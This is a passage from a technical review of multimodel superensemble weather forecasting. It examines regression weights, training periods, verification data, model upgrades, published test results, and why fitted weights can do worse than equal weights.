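Repeating this calculation for every variable, level and grid point produced the group's six or seven million coefficients. *A review of multimodel superensemble forecasting for weather, seasonal climate, and hurricanes* reports up to ten million. The weights for just nine fields, each consisting of one variable at one level, can exceed seven million. A grid of 384 by 192 points, typical for a global model of the resolution the group used, has about 74,000 points, so 11 members require about 800,000 weights per field.

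The seven million weights come from many separate regressions, each using only the record at its own grid point. Each regression estimates one weight per member from about 120 training days, so with 11 members there are about 11 days per weight. Adding grid points doesn't improve this ratio.

An alternative is to pool many locations in one fit. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) notes that regional fits need far shorter training periods but usually don't suit large and varied areas. With local fits, a model's weight can change within one country. In the group's maps for April to July 2000, one model had positive weights over the western United States and negative weights over the east.

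Because the fits are separate, the regression doesn't ensure that the combined wind, pressure and temperature are consistent with one another, even though each member's fields come from one set of equations. The error totals don't show any inconsistency that results. For 500-hectopascal heights, Krishnamurti and colleagues dealt with a related problem by combining the Laplacian of the height field, a measure of curvature that brings out troughs and ridges. They then solved for the heights from the combined Laplacian, and found that this worked better than combining the heights directly.

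### How much past to use

The group's rule of thumb for training was about four months of daily forecasts for global weather, six years for seasonal forecasts, and 60 past forecasts from each model for tropical cyclones. The forecasts in these samples are not all independent, because consecutive days often have similar weather and successive forecasts of one storm share much of their error. Sixty cyclone forecasts may represent only a few independent cases.

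In the temperature example, a short training record gives uncertain estimates of the biases and weights. If training days were independent, the standard error of member 1's bias would be about 0.7 degrees with 30 days and 0.34 with 120. The uncertainty of each weight would be about 0.15 with 30 days and 0.08 with 120. Member 2's weight is only 0.2, so 30 days would hardly be enough to distinguish it from zero. A longer record makes the estimates steadier, but its oldest days come from another season and perhaps from older versions of the models.

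The bias-removed mean needs less training data than the superensemble because it has no weights to estimate. Zhi and colleagues used a running training period, which drops the oldest day each time it adds a new one. They found that the best length was under 30 days in most areas for the bias-removed mean and about 45 days for the superensemble. Both lengths varied a great deal from place to place.

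Weights for rainfall take longer to settle. *Application of Multimodel Superensemble Technique* used six models and six monsoon seasons, or 732 days, and tracked the weights as the training record grew. Most models' weights settled after 130 days, but the last took 545, and the final fit used 600. These weights were averaged over the whole Indian region. Weights at a single grid point probably vary more, because averaging smooths out fluctuations.

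Seasonal forecasts provide so few cases that researchers often train on years after the one they forecast. The group's early tests trained on 1981 to 1988 and forecast 1979 and 1980. In *A multi-model superensemble algorithm for seasonal climate prediction using DEMETER forecasts* (2005), Yun, Stefanova and colleagues left out each of 15 years in turn and trained on the other 14, or 168 months. Testing this way is reasonable when the models do not change over the period, but a forecaster working in real time can train only on past years.

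### What counts as the truth

The method needs an observed value at every grid point, but most grid points have no instruments. For most variables, the group therefore used an analysis, which is a weather centre's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, made by combining observations with a short model forecast. The group usually used the analysis from the European centre, ECMWF.

A model that helped produce an analysis can share its errors. A shared error raises the covariance between the two, so the regression gives the model too much weight. In the 500-hectopascal study, Krishnamurti and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by using ECMWF's analysis without including ECMWF's forecasts among the members. When they repeated the training and scoring with the analysis from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, which did supply a member, the results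 were quite similar.

For rain, the group used satellite estimates from the Tropical Rainfall Measuring Mission and from microwave instruments on US defence satellites. When it deliberately trained with poorer rain estimates, the forecasts got worse.

Random errors in the truth that are unrelated to the members make the weights less certain but do not bias them. Systematic errors carry over into the forecast. If a satellite product shows 20 percent too little rain everywhere, *Ō* and every *bⱼ* fall by 20 percent, and therefore so does every weight. The superensemble then forecasts 20 percent less rain than it would with correct data. Scoring the forecast against the same satellite product would not reveal the error, because both would be too low by the same proportion.

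### Which days to keep

For 500-hectopascal heights, Krishnamurti and colleagues discarded days on which the superensemble's training error exceeded 120 metres and trained on 100 days of higher skill. Forecasts improved considerably. Because the method squares errors, a few very bad days can dominate the fit. Removing them may bring the weights closer to what suits ordinary weather, but it also removes difficult weather from the training record. The group calls the threshold arbitrary and doesn't report how results changed with other values.

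They also searched at each grid point over North America for the number of training days that gave the best six-day forecasts. Too few or too many days reduced skill, and the best number changed gradually from oceans to mountains to plains. But they found these numbers using the August 2000 forecasts themselves. A forecaster would have to choose the number beforehand, so the gain in real use would probably be smaller.

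Van Dyke and Krishnamurti, in *Superensemble Forecasts with a Suite of Mesoscale Models*, chose 110 training days by season for US temperature forecasts in spring 2006, dropping more of the winter as spring went on. For the May forecasts they left out December, January and February, so much of the training record came from the previous autumn. Their superensemble had errors 5 to 7 percent lower than those of the plain ensemble mean.

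Late in the work they found that the program had trained on the wrong days, comparing each forecast with the temperature observed one day earlier, so a forecast for Tuesday was scored against Monday. A computer crash destroyed data before they could repeat the whole test, but partial results suggested that the faulty training did slightly better than the correct one. They could not explain this. One likely reason the faulty version worked at all is that shifting a 110-day record by a day barely changes its average, so bias removal was almost unaffected. The shift should have degraded the covariances with the observations much more. If so, most of the 5 to 7 percent came from bias removal and little from identifying the models that best followed day-to-day changes.

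### The assumption that past errors recur

Applying old weights to new forecasts assumes, as Krishnamurti's patent puts it, that a model's past error "will likely occur in future forecasts". Yun and Krishnamurti's *Tropical Seasonal Precipitation Forecasts Using Multi-Model Superensemble Technique* refers to the "temporal resilience" of the weights. For the old weights to work, the averages, variances and covariances in the formula must be close to the same in the forecast phase as in the training phase.

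A model's systematic errors should persist to some extent. *A review of multimodel superensemble forecasting* traces them to features such as the model's resolution and its treatment of mountains, lakes and clouds, which stay the same until someone changes the model. But the training averages do not hold exactly. If they had in August 2000, the superensemble's six-day height forecasts would have had no systematic errors. The forecasts still had some, though smaller than those of the member models.

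Model upgrades break the assumption most abruptly. Suppose the developers of member 1 in the temperature example remove its warm bias of 2 degrees, so that its forecast for today is 23 instead of 25. A superensemble with the old averages would still subtract 22, and the superensemble forecast would fall from 22.2 to 21.0. The improvement to member 1 would make the superensemble 1.2 degrees too cold. Krishnamurti and colleagues acknowledge that drastic changes in the members invalidate the statistics.

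*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) examines the German weather service's wind-gust forecasts from 2010 to 2023 and identifies three updates, in March 2017, May 2018 and February 2021, that drastically changed the systematic errors. A superensemble is more exposed to such changes than a correction of one model, because any of its members can be updated. If each of 11 members had one important upgrade a year, at unrelated times, an upgrade would arrive every 33 days on average, and few four-month training periods would be free of them.

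The best remedy for a model change is to run the new version on past starting states, which gives an unbroken training record. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) notes that these reforecasts take a lot of computing and storage. A superensemble would need them from every centre. Refitting daily, which the patent allows for, needs less computing but takes time to work. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020) reports that even adaptive corrections often get worse for a while after a model change.

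Training data from before a model upgrade can still be worth keeping if the upgrade was small and the recent record is short. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) cites a 2020 comparison in which training on several years of data, regardless of model changes, did better than training on only the most recent days. That comparison tested corrections of an ensemble forecast, not a superensemble, but the trade-off is the same.

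The superensemble's pull towards the training average helps when that average is still right, but causes an error when the season changes. Suppose the weather has become 5 degrees warmer since the training phase and the members have forecast the warming correctly, with their biases unchanged. The bias-removed mean rises by the full 5 degrees, but the superensemble in the example rises by only 0.8 × 5 = 4 degrees, so it is 1 degree too cold. In general, the shortfall is (1 − Σ*aᵢ*) times the seasonal change.

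For longer forecasts, the group removed the normal seasonal cycle from both forecasts and observations before fitting the weights (Yun, Krishnamurti and Vijaya Kumar, *Improvement of Long-Term Forecasts Using Multi-Model Superensemble Technique*). If the cycle stays in, every model that makes July warmer than January has a high covariance with the observations, whether or not it can predict which Julys will be warmer than usual. In 2002, Kharin and Zwiers found that a regression-based combination did worse than the multimodel mean. Yun and colleagues attribute this to Kharin and Zwiers removing the seasonal mean only after calculating the weights.

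Training only on the same season in earlier years would also help, but it leaves fewer cases. For rain at four European locations, *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that the smaller sample hurt the forecasts more than the seasonal match helped them. Two established methods of correcting a single ensemble did best or nearly best when trained on the latest 720 days.

Rare events are hard to forecast because the training record contains so few of them. A four-month record at one grid point may include no extreme rainfall, so the regression applies a relationship fitted to ordinary days to conditions outside its training data. This worked for Halong, but weights that nearly double the members' departures also do so when the forecast is a false alarm. For days with more than 75 millimetres of rain, Krishnamurti and colleagues found that the superensemble generally forecast only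 about half the observed amount. If every member misses an extreme event, their departures are small, and weights fitted to ordinary days cannot recover it.

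## Results for global weather, rainfall and seasonal climate

In Florida State's published tests, the superensemble nearly always outperformed its members and their plain average. It is harder to tell how much of that lead came from the weights, because the superensemble also removes biases and scales the members' departures. The most informative comparison is therefore with the bias-removed mean on days outside the training phase, but many of the tests used an uncorrected average instead.

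### Winds in August 1998

One early test used three-day forecasts of the wind at 850 hectopascals, about 1.5 kilometres above sea level, from seven operational models: those of ECMWF, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, the US weather service and the US Navy. Krishnamurti and colleagues added the models to the plain mean and the superensemble one at a time, from most to least accurate, and calculated the global root-mean-square error each time. The plain mean's error grew with each model added after the third. The superensemble's error stayed near 3.6 metres per second from four models to seven.

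The plain mean got worse because each weak model counted as much as the best one. Suppose three models each have an error of 4 metres per second, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Their mean has an error of about 3.3 metres per second. Adding a fourth model with the same correlation to the others increases the mean's error if the new model's own error is above about 4.5, which is only 13 percent larger than theirs. Regression avoids this by giving the weak model a small weight.

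A forecaster can also avoid the harm done by weak models by leaving them out. The fair comparison is therefore between the superensemble of seven models and the plain mean of the best three, and that gap is much smaller than the gap between the superensemble and the plain mean of all seven. The plain mean was also uncorrected, and half of the improvement in this test came from correcting a single model. The test shows that the superensemble tolerates poor models, but not that unequal weights beat a corrected average of good ones.

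### Heights in August and September 2000

The group's most detailed results are for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, which lies at about 5.5 kilometres and shows the troughs and ridges that steer the weather. The usual score for such maps is the anomaly correlation. At each grid point, let *f* be the forecast height minus the normal height for the time of year, and *v* the analysed height minus the same normal. With *f̄* and *v̄* as the averages over the area,

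anomaly correlation = Σ(*f* − *f̄*)(*v* − *v̄*) / √[Σ(*f* − *f̄*)² Σ(*v* − *v̄*)²].

A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters generally consider forecasts useful down to a score of about 0.6. The score does not drop if a forecast is 20 metres too high everywhere, or if its departures from normal are all 20 percent too small. Biases that vary from region to region do lower it.

Krishnamurti and colleagues trained on forecasts from 20 March to 15 July 2000. They give these global averages for 20 August to 17 September:

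| Forecast | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superensemble | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.881 | 0.799 |
| Plain mean | 0.983 | 0.935 | 0.827 | 0.756 |
| Best single model | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.824 | 0.713 |

On day 6 the superensemble was 12 percent above the best model, and the plain mean was halfway between them. Day 6 is the only day in the global figures when this was true, although Krishnamurti and colleagues describe the mean as roughly halfway in general. On the first five days the mean was within 0.005 of the best model, so nearly all of the superensemble's advantage came from the regression. The table has no bias-removed mean, so it doesn't show how much of that advantage came from bias removal and how much from the weights.

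The test days came more than a month after the training days, so the two sets were properly separate. But there were only 29 test days, all from one season, and they may not have been independent, because a large weather pattern can last a week or more. The group also made choices that helped the superensemble but not the plain mean, such as discarding poor training days and fitting the curvature of the height field instead of the heights.

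A second calculation without the two best models suggests that the quality of the models mattered more than how they were weighted. The superensemble's day-6 score fell from 0.799 to 0.740, below the 0.756 that the plain mean reached with all the models. Krishnamurti and colleagues put the contribution of the best models at 1 to 2 percent. That matches their figures for the first two days, but by day 6 the contribution was 8 percent.

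The result also depended on how the group solved the equations for the weights. Switching to singular value decomposition raised the day-6 score to 0.845 on the same 29 days, a gain slightly larger than the superensemble's original lead over the plain mean.

The group measured root-mean-square error for tropical heights, and plain averaging accounted for most of the improvement over the best model. At two days the superensemble's error was about 40 percent below the best model's, and the plain mean's was 28 percent below. At five days the reductions were 52 and 46 percent. Krishnamurti and colleagues date this comparison to July 2000 in one place and to June to August in another. Both periods overlap their usual training phase, so some test days may have helped set the weights.

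### Rainfall

Frederick Sanders, the MIT meteorologist who had studied consensus forecasts in the 1970s, often lectured at Florida State and liked to object that the 500-hectopascal anomaly correlation "was not weather". He thought rain and severe storms were what mattered. Krishnamurti's group reported its largest gains in rainfall forecasts.

The first rainfall superensemble used only Florida State's own model, started from five different satellite estimates of rain. Krishnamurti (2000), in *Improving tropical precipitation forecasts from a multianalysis superensemble*, called this a multianalysis system. The group then added operational models from other centres. Its main tests were:

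| Period | Measure | Result for the superensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 August 1998 | Correlation with satellite rain, tropics | About 0.7 on day 3 |
| 1–15 April 2000 | Root-mean-square error, 50°S–50°N | Lower than the members and the bias-removed mean |
| August 2000 | Equitable threat score | Highest at all five rain thresholds |
| September–October 2000 | Correlation with satellite rain, global | 0.8, 0.62 and 0.55 on days 1, 2 and 3 |

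The equitable threat score measures how well a forecast places rain above some threshold, such as 25 millimetres a day. It divides the number of correct forecasts of such rain by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms, after subtracting the number of correct forecasts expected by chance from both. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a random one about 0.

From this work the group concluded that the superensemble's rainfall skill was 40 to 120 percent higher than that of the best global models. The claim is based on root-mean-square error and the equitable threat score, according to the 2003 paper on heights. An error can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the upper figure presumably refers to threat scores, where a large percentage gain can be a small absolute change. For example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.22 is a gain of 120 percent, but the forecast still misplaces most of the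 rain. Krishnamurti and colleagues wrote that the gains in threat score looked large but "should still be regarded as modest".

The claim also compares the superensemble with single models, not with an average. *Real-time multianalysis-multimodel superensemble forecasts of precipitation using TRMM and SSM/I products* (Krishnamurti, 2001) reports that the eleven-member system had higher skill than both the plain mean and the bias-removed mean. For April 2000, Krishnamurti and colleagues call the improvement over the bias-removed mean "noticeable" but don't give a number. The system had only 75 days of training, or fewer than seven days for each of the eleven weights at a grid point, so any gain counts in the method's favor, but fifteen test days are too few to establish the size of the gain.

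The group used the same satellite estimates for training and scoring, which probably favoured the superensemble over the operational models. Systematic errors in those estimates counted against the uncorrected models from other centres but much less against the superensemble. The bias-removed mean would share most of this advantage.

The group also examined about ten floods, including those in Mozambique in February 2000. The superensemble's three-day forecasts reproduced the heavy rain there well. These cases show that the forecasts could be useful, but because the group only chose cases where floods occurred, the results can't be used to estimate how often the method gives false alarms.

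### Seasonal climate

The seasonal experiments used eight of about 31 atmospheric models from a comparison project in which research groups had simulated 1979 to 1988 using observed sea temperatures. In the first test, which held back 1979 and 1980 from training, the superensemble's errors for the north-south wind over the tropics were markedly lower than those of the member models or their mean.

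Rainfall was harder to forecast. For the Asian and North American summer monsoons, Krishnamurti's group forecast each of the ten years with weights fitted to the other nine. Most of the individual models did worse than climatology, the forecast that every season will be normal. The superensemble did only slightly better than climatology and somewhat better than the bias-removed mean.

This pattern is what one would expect from models with little skill. Suppose a model's departures from normal are as large as the real ones, with variance *σ*², and have a correlation of *r* with them. Once its bias is gone, its mean squared error is

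2(1 − *r*)*σ*².

Climatology has a mean squared error of *σ*², so the model beats it only if *r* is above 0.5. If *r* is 0.3, the model's root-mean-square error is 18 percent higher than climatology's. Regression multiplies the departures by *r*, which reduces the mean squared error to (1 − *r*²)*σ*². The root-mean-square error is then 5 percent lower than climatology's, even though the forecast contains no new information. A superensemble can therefore have a lower error than both its members and climatology just by shrinking weak signals.

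The group also scored monsoon rain forecasts by anomaly correlation, which does not rise when every departure is shrunk by the same factor. The superensemble generally had the highest correlations too, so its weights may have done more than shrink the departures. The evidence is weak, with ten summers per region, and several seasonal studies by other groups found that equal weights did as well or better.

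### Rain in Piedmont

A test in north-west Italy comes closer to separating the effects. Cane and Milelli (2010), in *Multimodel SuperEnsemble technique for quantitative precipitation forecasts in Piemonte region*, compared the plain mean, the bias-removed mean and the superensemble on the same forecasts from September 2006 to August 2008. They combined eight runs of four models (ECMWF's global model and three finer regional ones) and retrained every day on a moving 365-day window. The observations came from 342 rain gauges, grouped into the 13 areas that the regional environment agency uses for flood warnings.

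The plain mean forecast rain too often, which led to many false alarms. The superensemble and the bias-removed mean both forecast it about as often as it occurred. The two differed little for the highest rainfall within each area, and Cane and Milelli suggest that bias removal accounted for most of the improvement. For the area's average rainfall, the superensemble gave fewer false alarms than the bias-removed mean but also caught fewer real events. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed flood.

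All three combinations also set the rain to zero when past results suggested that a forecast of rain was more likely to be wrong than right. Without this rule, a weighted sum of several models is rarely exactly zero, because one model that forecasts rain is enough to produce drizzle. The rule helped mainly with light rain.

The agency ran a smaller version daily, with four runs of two models. This version performed well in the winter of 2007–08, when precipitation was about 40 percent below normal and the individual models forecast far too much. CIMA Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and precipitation forecasting* describes doctoral research that the agency has since funded on combining rainfall forecasts with machine learning.

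### Tests on the TIGGE archive

Since October 2006, weather centres have contributed their ensemble forecasts to a shared archive called TIGGE, the THORPEX Interactive Grand Global Ensemble. Researchers can download them after a 48-hour delay. This lets anyone test a combination of forecasts without arranging access to each centre's model.

Zhi and colleagues used this archive for their August 2007 comparison, in which the superensemble did better than the bias-removed mean up to five days ahead. They got this result after choosing the best training length separately at each grid point. With a fixed training period of 61 days, the superensemble's four-day height forecasts were only about as good as ECMWF's, and the bias-removed mean's were usually worse. If they chose the training lengths using the same days they scored, the reported gains are too high for both methods, and probably more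 so for the superensemble because it has more parameters to fit. For temperatures at 500 hectopascals six and seven days ahead, the bias-removed mean did slightly better, with errors 10 percent below the best model's, compared with 8 percent for the superensemble.

*Application of Multimodel Superensemble Technique on the TIGGE Suite of Operational Models* separated training from testing more cleanly, using the monsoons of 2008 to 2013 to set the weights and dates in 2014 to test them. On 5 June 2014, when the monsoon reached India, the superensemble had the lowest one-day error of any model, 8.5 millimetres, and the highest correlation with the observed rain, 0.49. But the study covers only a few dates and omits the equal-weight mean, on the grounds that the superensemble often beats it. The forecast rain also varied from place to place only about 0.42 times as much as the observed rain,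 if that figure is the ratio plotted in the paper's diagrams. A forecast this smooth can have a low average error and still miss the heaviest rain.

Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, asked whether combining models is necessary. They pooled the ensembles of nine centres for the winter of 2008–09, weighting every member equally, and scored the pool's probability forecasts of temperature outside the tropics. The nine-centre pool was no better than ECMWF's ensemble alone. A pool of the best four ensembles, from ECMWF, Britain, Canada and the United States, was better than ECMWF's alone, but a pool without ECMWF was not.

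They then corrected ECMWF's ensemble by itself. The centre reruns its current model on dates from the past 18 years, and five weekly start dates from each year gave 90 training cases from the same season as the forecast. The corrected ensemble was at least as good as the pool of four. Scoring against a US analysis or station observations changed the results only slightly, so the outcome did not depend on using ECMWF's own analysis.

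Florida State's experiments didn't include this hard test, because they compared a corrected combination with an uncorrected best model. A centre with a good model and a long set of reruns can correct that model too. Hagedorn and colleagues did not test regression weights, but they note that some researchers had reported gains over equal weights while others had found significant gains very difficult to achieve.

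### Current practice

Weather services still combine models with unequal weights, but many now update the weights continuously instead of fitting them once by regression. The US National Weather Service's National Blend of Models first subtracts a running estimate of each member's bias. It then weights the members in inverse proportion to their recent errors, with older errors counting for less each day. Because this method doesn't use covariances between members, near-duplicates can't produce extreme weights, but the weights also don't account for the information those members share.

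Météo-France uses a method called expert aggregation. All members start with equal weights. After each forecast, those that would have reduced the error gain weight and the others lose it. The weights are never negative and always sum to one. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, tested several versions at 33 French stations from March 2020 to September 2023, for temperatures between 6 and 84 hours ahead:

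| Forecast | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of all members | 1.41°C |
| Best member, chosen afterwards | 1.37°C |
| National Blend method | 1.31°C |
| Expert aggregation, best versions | 1.24°C |
| Best fixed weights, chosen afterwards | 1.23°C |

Each day's weights were computed only from earlier days, so no forecast was tested on the data used to train it. Expert aggregation beat the best member and nearly matched the best fixed weights, even though both were chosen in hindsight. Its lead over the National Blend method was statistically significant for up to 93 percent of station and lead-time combinations.

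The 12 percent lead over the plain mean is partly due to an unusual set of members, which nobody would choose to average equally. The set included three models in both raw and statistically corrected form, and one of the raw models had an error of 2.27°C. It also included five points from a corrected ensemble's temperature distribution, four of them deliberately too cold or too warm. The cold and warm members largely cancelled out, leaving the plain mean with a bias of only −0.03°C, but the poor raw models still had the same weight as the other members.

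Most of the National Blend method's 7 percent improvement over the plain mean probably came from removing biases, because its weights stayed fairly close to equal after that step in the example that Pfitzner and colleagues plot. Expert aggregation lowered the error by a further 5 percent, which suggests that weighting can help when the members differ greatly in quality.

Pfitzner and colleagues left out multiple regression because it needs a separate training phase, so their study doesn't show how a superensemble would have scored. They did compare how much past data to use. Météo-France's operational version uses the past 60 days, which was the least accurate window tested. Errors fell considerably as the window approached a year and again included the season of the forecast.

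Weights that are positive and sum to one keep the forecast between the lowest and highest members. This avoids the extreme amplification that regression can produce, but it also prevents the forecast from correcting an error that all the members share. During ten days one December in Chamonix, every member was too warm except the two coldest points from the ensemble. Those two had performed poorly on average for so long that their weights were close to zero, so the combined forecast was too warm.

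## Why fitted weights can do worse than equal weights, and the remedies

Regression can give a member a negative weight, which can place the combined forecast outside the range of its members. Negative weights arise mostly when members resemble one another (collinearity). Collinearity also makes the weights unstable, so a small change in the training record changes them greatly. Forecasters usually have few past cases for estimating weights, and in several studies of seasonal forecasts, fitted weights did worse than the plain average.

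### How a good member can get a negative weight

Suppose two members have no bias. Their errors have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *r*, and their weights, *w*₁ and 1 − *w*₁, sum to one. The error variance of the combination is

*w*₁²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*₁)²*s*₂² + 2*w*₁(1 − *w*₁)*rs*₁*s*₂.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *w*₁ is zero. Dividing it by two gives

*w*₁*s*₁² − (1 − *w*₁)*s*₂² + (1 − 2*w*₁)*rs*₁*s*₂ = 0,

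and solving for *w*₁ gives

*w*₁ = (*s*₂² − *rs*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*rs*₁*s*₂).

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they are identical. The numerator is negative whenever *r* is greater than *s*₂/*s*₁. If member 1 has an error of 100 miles and member 2 an error of 60, member 1's weight turns negative once *r* exceeds 0.6:

| *r* | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Error with these weights (miles) | Error of plain average (miles) |
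|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 51.4 | 58.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 59.6 | 70.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 60.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 1.30 | 56.9 | 76.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 1.64 | 49.4 | 78.1 |

At *r* = 0.8 the combined forecast equals member 2's forecast minus 0.3 times the difference between the two (member 1's forecast minus member 2's). If member 1 puts a storm 40 miles east of member 2's position, the combination puts it 12 miles west of member 2's position. The two members usually err in the same direction, and member 1 errs by more, so when member 1's position is farther east, both are probably too far east.

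A weight measures what a model adds once the forecast already includes the others, so it can be negative even when the model's forecasts are positively correlated with the observations. In the example, member 1 has a weight of −0.3, which people often take to mean a negative correlation. But if the storm's true position varies with a standard deviation of 200 miles and the errors are unrelated to it, the correlation is 200/√(200² + 100²), or 0.89. The negative weights that the Florida State group mapped over the eastern United States for one model therefore don't show that the model was bad there.

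Some forecasters reject negative weights anyway. Peña and van den Dool (2008), in *Consolidation of Multimodel Forecasts by Ridge Regression*, accept that such weights can be mathematically right when members are collinear, but argue that a user would not believe a forecast of cold weather based on a model that predicts warmth. They also argue that it is hard to build a probability distribution from negative weights.

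A better reason for caution is that negative weights depend on knowing *r* accurately. Suppose a forecaster estimates *r* as 0.8 and uses weights of −0.3 and 1.3, but the true value is 0.5. The combination then has an error of 68 miles, compared with 60 for member 2 alone. If the estimate had been right, the gain over member 2 would have been only 3 miles.

### What it costs to estimate the weights

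Let *σ*² be the mean squared error that would remain if the forecaster knew the best fixed weights exactly. With *p* coefficients estimated from *n* independent cases, the squared error on the training data averages only *σ*²(1 − *p*/*n*), because the regression has partly fitted the noise in those particular cases. On a new case the error is larger than *σ*². Siegert and Stephenson (2019), in *Forecast Recalibration and Multimodel Combination*, give the standard formula for its variance,

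*σ*²(1 + *x*′(*X*′*X*)⁻¹*x*),

where *X* is the table of training forecasts and *x* holds the new ones. The second term comes from errors in the estimated coefficients. Its average over the training cases is exactly *p*/*n*, so for new cases of a similar kind

squared error ≈ *σ*²(1 + *p*/*n*).

When *n* is only a few times *p*, this underestimates the added error. If the members' forecasts are normally distributed, a more exact factor is 1 + *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1).

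For the global weather forecasts, with 11 weights and 120 training days, the approximate formula gives an increase of 9 percent in squared error, or about 4.5 percent in root-mean-square error. The actual increase is larger because consecutive days have similar weather, but weights that distinguish good models from bad ones could plausibly offset it. The increase is harder to offset for seasonal forecasts with nine weights fitted to 18 years of data, where the approximate formula gives 50 percent in squared error and the more exact one gives 113 percent.

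Equal weights avoid most of this estimation error, so fitted weights do better only if the best possible weights would reduce the error by more than estimating them adds. For the two hurricane models described earlier, with errors of 186 and 216 miles, the best weights would reduce the squared error of the plain average by only about 3 percent. With one free weight to estimate, a forecaster would need more than 33 independent cases for the fitted weights to do as well as the plain average.

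Collinearity doesn't appear in the formula. Two similar members may get badly wrong weights, such as 2 and −1 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, but the errors in the weights largely cancel as long as the members keep giving nearly the same forecast. The errors stop cancelling when the members disagree more than they did in training, for example after one of them is upgraded. The term *x*′(*X*′*X*)⁻¹*x* is then far above its average.

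Hurricane forecasts add a further difficulty, because successive forecasts of one storm are not independent cases. Two 72-hour forecasts that start six hours apart cover 66 of the same hours. If a model misplaces the area of high pressure that steers the storm, both forecasts will probably miss in the same direction. Suppose a training set has *n* forecasts, with *m* from each storm, and the errors of any two forecasts of the same storm have a correlation of *ρ*. For estimating a bias, the set is worth only

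*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. Sixty forecasts from six storms, with *ρ* = 0.5, are worth about 11.

For estimating a weight, the loss of effective cases depends on how strongly both the errors and the members' departures persist within a storm, so the product of their two correlations replaces *ρ*. If each correlation is 0.5, the 60 forecasts are worth about 18 cases. The error added by estimating five weights then rises from 8 percent of the squared error to 27 percent. A test that leaves out single forecasts but trains on others from the same storm will hide much of this added error, so a fair test has to leave out whole storms.

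### Fitted and equal weights in seasonal forecasts

Regression is hardest in seasonal forecasting, because each year supplies only one case for a given month. Kharin and Zwiers found in 2002 that a regression on all the models did worse than the multimodel mean. The most successful of their more elaborate methods, according to Peña and van den Dool, averaged the models equally and then fitted a single line from that average to the observations. This method scales departures, as regression does, but estimates only one slope instead of one weight per model. It is also a fairer benchmark for a superensemble than the bias-removed mean, which does not scale them.

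Krishnamurti's group blamed Kharin and Zwiers's result on removing the seasonal mean after fitting the weights instead of before. That explanation can't account for what Peña and van den Dool found, because they removed each model's average error separately for each starting month and lead time before fitting the weights. They combined monthly forecasts of sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific from 1981 to 2001. Seven of their nine models came from the European DEMETER project and two, one of them purely statistical, came from the US weather service. To test each year, they left it out along with two others chosen at random and trained on the remaining 18.

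Ordinary regression fitted and scored on all 21 years correlated much more strongly with the observed pattern than the equal-weight mean did. On years left out of the fitting, its correlation was lower than that of most of the individual models.

Siegert and Stephenson ran a similar test with six models and about 30 years of data, forecasting December temperatures in the central equatorial Pacific from August. They left out one year at a time. Their equal-weight forecast included a fitted slope, so the comparison isolates the effect of unequal weights:

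| Method | Range of weights | Mean squared error on years left out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.16 | 0.281 |
| Ordinary regression | −0.16 to 0.66 | 0.330 |
| Weights held near a common value | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.277 |

Ordinary regression raised the squared error by 17 percent. If unequal weights have no real advantage, the approximate formula gives the same increase for estimating six weights instead of one slope from 28 training years. The more exact formula gives about 24 percent, so unequal weights may have had a small advantage that was smaller than the error added by estimating them. All six models were fairly good, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91 with the observed temperatures. Siegert and Stephenson also point out that such models share the same basic physics and modelling knowledge, so their ideal weights are unlikely to differ much.

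Florida State's own seasonal results were mixed. Yun and Krishnamurti combined six models' forecasts of monthly rainfall over part of the tropics for 1987 and 1988. The bias-removed mean had an error of around 2.5 millimetres a day. Ordinary regression did better, and a version using singular value decomposition did better still, with an error about 0.5 millimetres a day, or roughly 20 percent, lower than the mean's. But scaling alone could achieve a similar reduction. In the earlier example of a model whose departures have a correlation of 0.3 with the real ones, correct scaling reduces the error by 19 percent.

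Two years later the group reported a less favourable result. In *Multi Model Synthetic Superensemble Prediction System*, Yun, Stefanova and Krishnamurti (2004) wrote that a superensemble of the DEMETER models "does not lead to a significant increase of extended forecast skill". They proposed correcting each model's recurring spatial patterns before combining the models. In Yun and colleagues' 2005 tests on 15 years of rainfall forecasts, this correction raised anomaly correlations by about 10 percent over both the original bias-removed mean and the original superensemble, but lowered root-mean-square errors by only 1 to 2 percent. The correlations for all the combinations were still low, between 0.17 and 0.32. The original superensemble did best on one measure, forecasting whether rainfall would be above normal.

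### Singular value decomposition, ridge regression and shrinkage

The group's main remedy for collinearity was to solve the equations for the weights by singular value decomposition. In the earlier worked example, the two temperature models' forecasts each had a variance of 25. If their covariance were instead 24, their correlation would be 0.96. Singular value decomposition splits these forecasts into two uncorrelated combinations, the sum and the difference. The singular values, which measure how much the forecasts vary in each combination, are 25 + 24 = 49 for the sum and 25 − 24 = 1 for the difference.

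Regression finds the weights by dividing each combination's covariance with the observations by its singular value. An error in the difference's covariance therefore affects the weights 49 times as much as an equal error in the sum's. The method of Yun and colleagues discards combinations with small singular values, which in this example leaves only the sum, so both models get the same weight. When members are very similar, a superensemble that uses singular value decomposition is close to a scaled plain average.

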